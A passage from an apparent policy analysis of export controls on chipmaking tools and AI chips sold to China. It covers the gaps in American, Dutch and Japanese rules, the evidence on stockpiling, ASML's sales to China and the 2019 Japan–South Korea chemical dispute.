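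Sjoerdsma has an obvious interest in protecting ASML's sales, but his objection is reasonable. Defenders of the American policy can reply that China must buy more chips once it has used up the ones it has, while a scanner lets it produce its own for years. That is a good argument for restricting tools first if the aim is to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. It supports the military argument that Washington gave its allies less well, because a Chinese laboratory can simulate a missile just as well on a chip from Nvidia as on one from Huawei. The payment to the US government weakens the military argument further, because sharing the revenue does not reduce the security risk.

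The United States has also treated some allies as risks. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that would have limited sales to parts of the EU. Two European commissioners replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". BIS later stopped enforcing the system, but by then European officials had seen how quickly American rules could change.

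These inconsistencies could also have legal effects. A toolmaker challenging a Dutch refusal to license an export could point out that the United States sells China the kind of product the machine would help to make. This would not bind a European court, but it would be awkward for the Dutch government if it had relied on American warnings. The argument would be weaker if Congress passed the tighter limits on AI chip sales that the defence bill of December 2026 reportedly contains.

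Some allied officials support Washington's case for tool controls, but allied doubts about it are not just a cover for commercial interests. The United States can do more about these doubts than about the other obstacles, because it can make its own chip policy consistent without any change in allied law.

### What the delays and gaps allowed

Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023, but Japan did not apply its controls until July and the Netherlands until September. CSIS argues that Chinese companies used those months for a "massive stockpiling effort". It cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China's imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

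The increase is consistent with stockpiling but does not prove it. Chinese factories could no longer buy many American tools after October 2022, so some of the purchases may have replaced those. Others were probably for new factories that China was building anyway to make older types of chip. Toolmakers also often deliver machines long after customers order them, so a scanner that arrived in July 2023 may have been ordered before anyone in China knew about the Dutch plan.

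Customs totals also do not show which models the factories bought. A better test would compare the same companies' deliveries of listed and unlisted tools before and after the controls. If deliveries of listed tools rose sharply just before the deadline and then fell, while those of unlisted tools did not, stockpiling would be the most likely cause.

Two months is also a short period for such an expensive product, and China's share of a company's sales can swing without any new export control. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third, according to Taipei Times (2025), although the Dutch list did not change in between. Caixin Global (2026) links ASML's surge in sales to China to a backlog of orders. At Tokyo Electron, China's share fell by 8.4 percentage points in early 2025, partly because the company had shipped some machines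 a quarter early, according to AllMind AI's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

Chinese factories' purchases after the controls began may matter more than those made during the few months of delay. In 2024, the first full year of the Dutch controls, China still accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's machine sales. IO+ reports that Chinese factories bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are now thought to be running in China. Either the machines were not on the control lists or officials licensed them, so the limits of the controls let China buy more equipment than the delay did.

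American rules had the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model released in May 2024 on Nvidia chips that it had stockpiled before October 2022. It trained a later model, R1, on a type of Nvidia chip that American companies could legally sell to China until October 2023. The United States took a year to close that gap, even though it did not have to negotiate with anyone.

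A control can also fail because production moves out of its reach. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trade partners. It began requiring individual licences to sell South Korea hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning, as well as fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals. Japanese suppliers dominated this trade, so the measure alarmed Korean manufacturers.

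According to the World Bank analysis, the suppliers kept their customers by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan's rules applied to goods leaving Japan. A chemical made at a Japanese-owned plant in South Korea and delivered to a factory there did not cross Japan's border.

Toolmakers would find this harder to copy. A lithography or etching machine contains parts from many specialised suppliers, and a company cannot quickly train a new workforce to assemble it. A Japanese toolmaker would also need a licence from METI to send the designs of a listed tool abroad. METI might grant one fairly easily for a friendly country such as Singapore, and Japan would then have little legal control over machines that the Singapore factory sold to China.

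American law partly closes this route, because the December 2024 exemption for exports from Japan does not cover a subsidiary in Singapore. An extraterritorial American rule, of a kind the Dutch government rejects, therefore makes Japan's controls harder to avoid.
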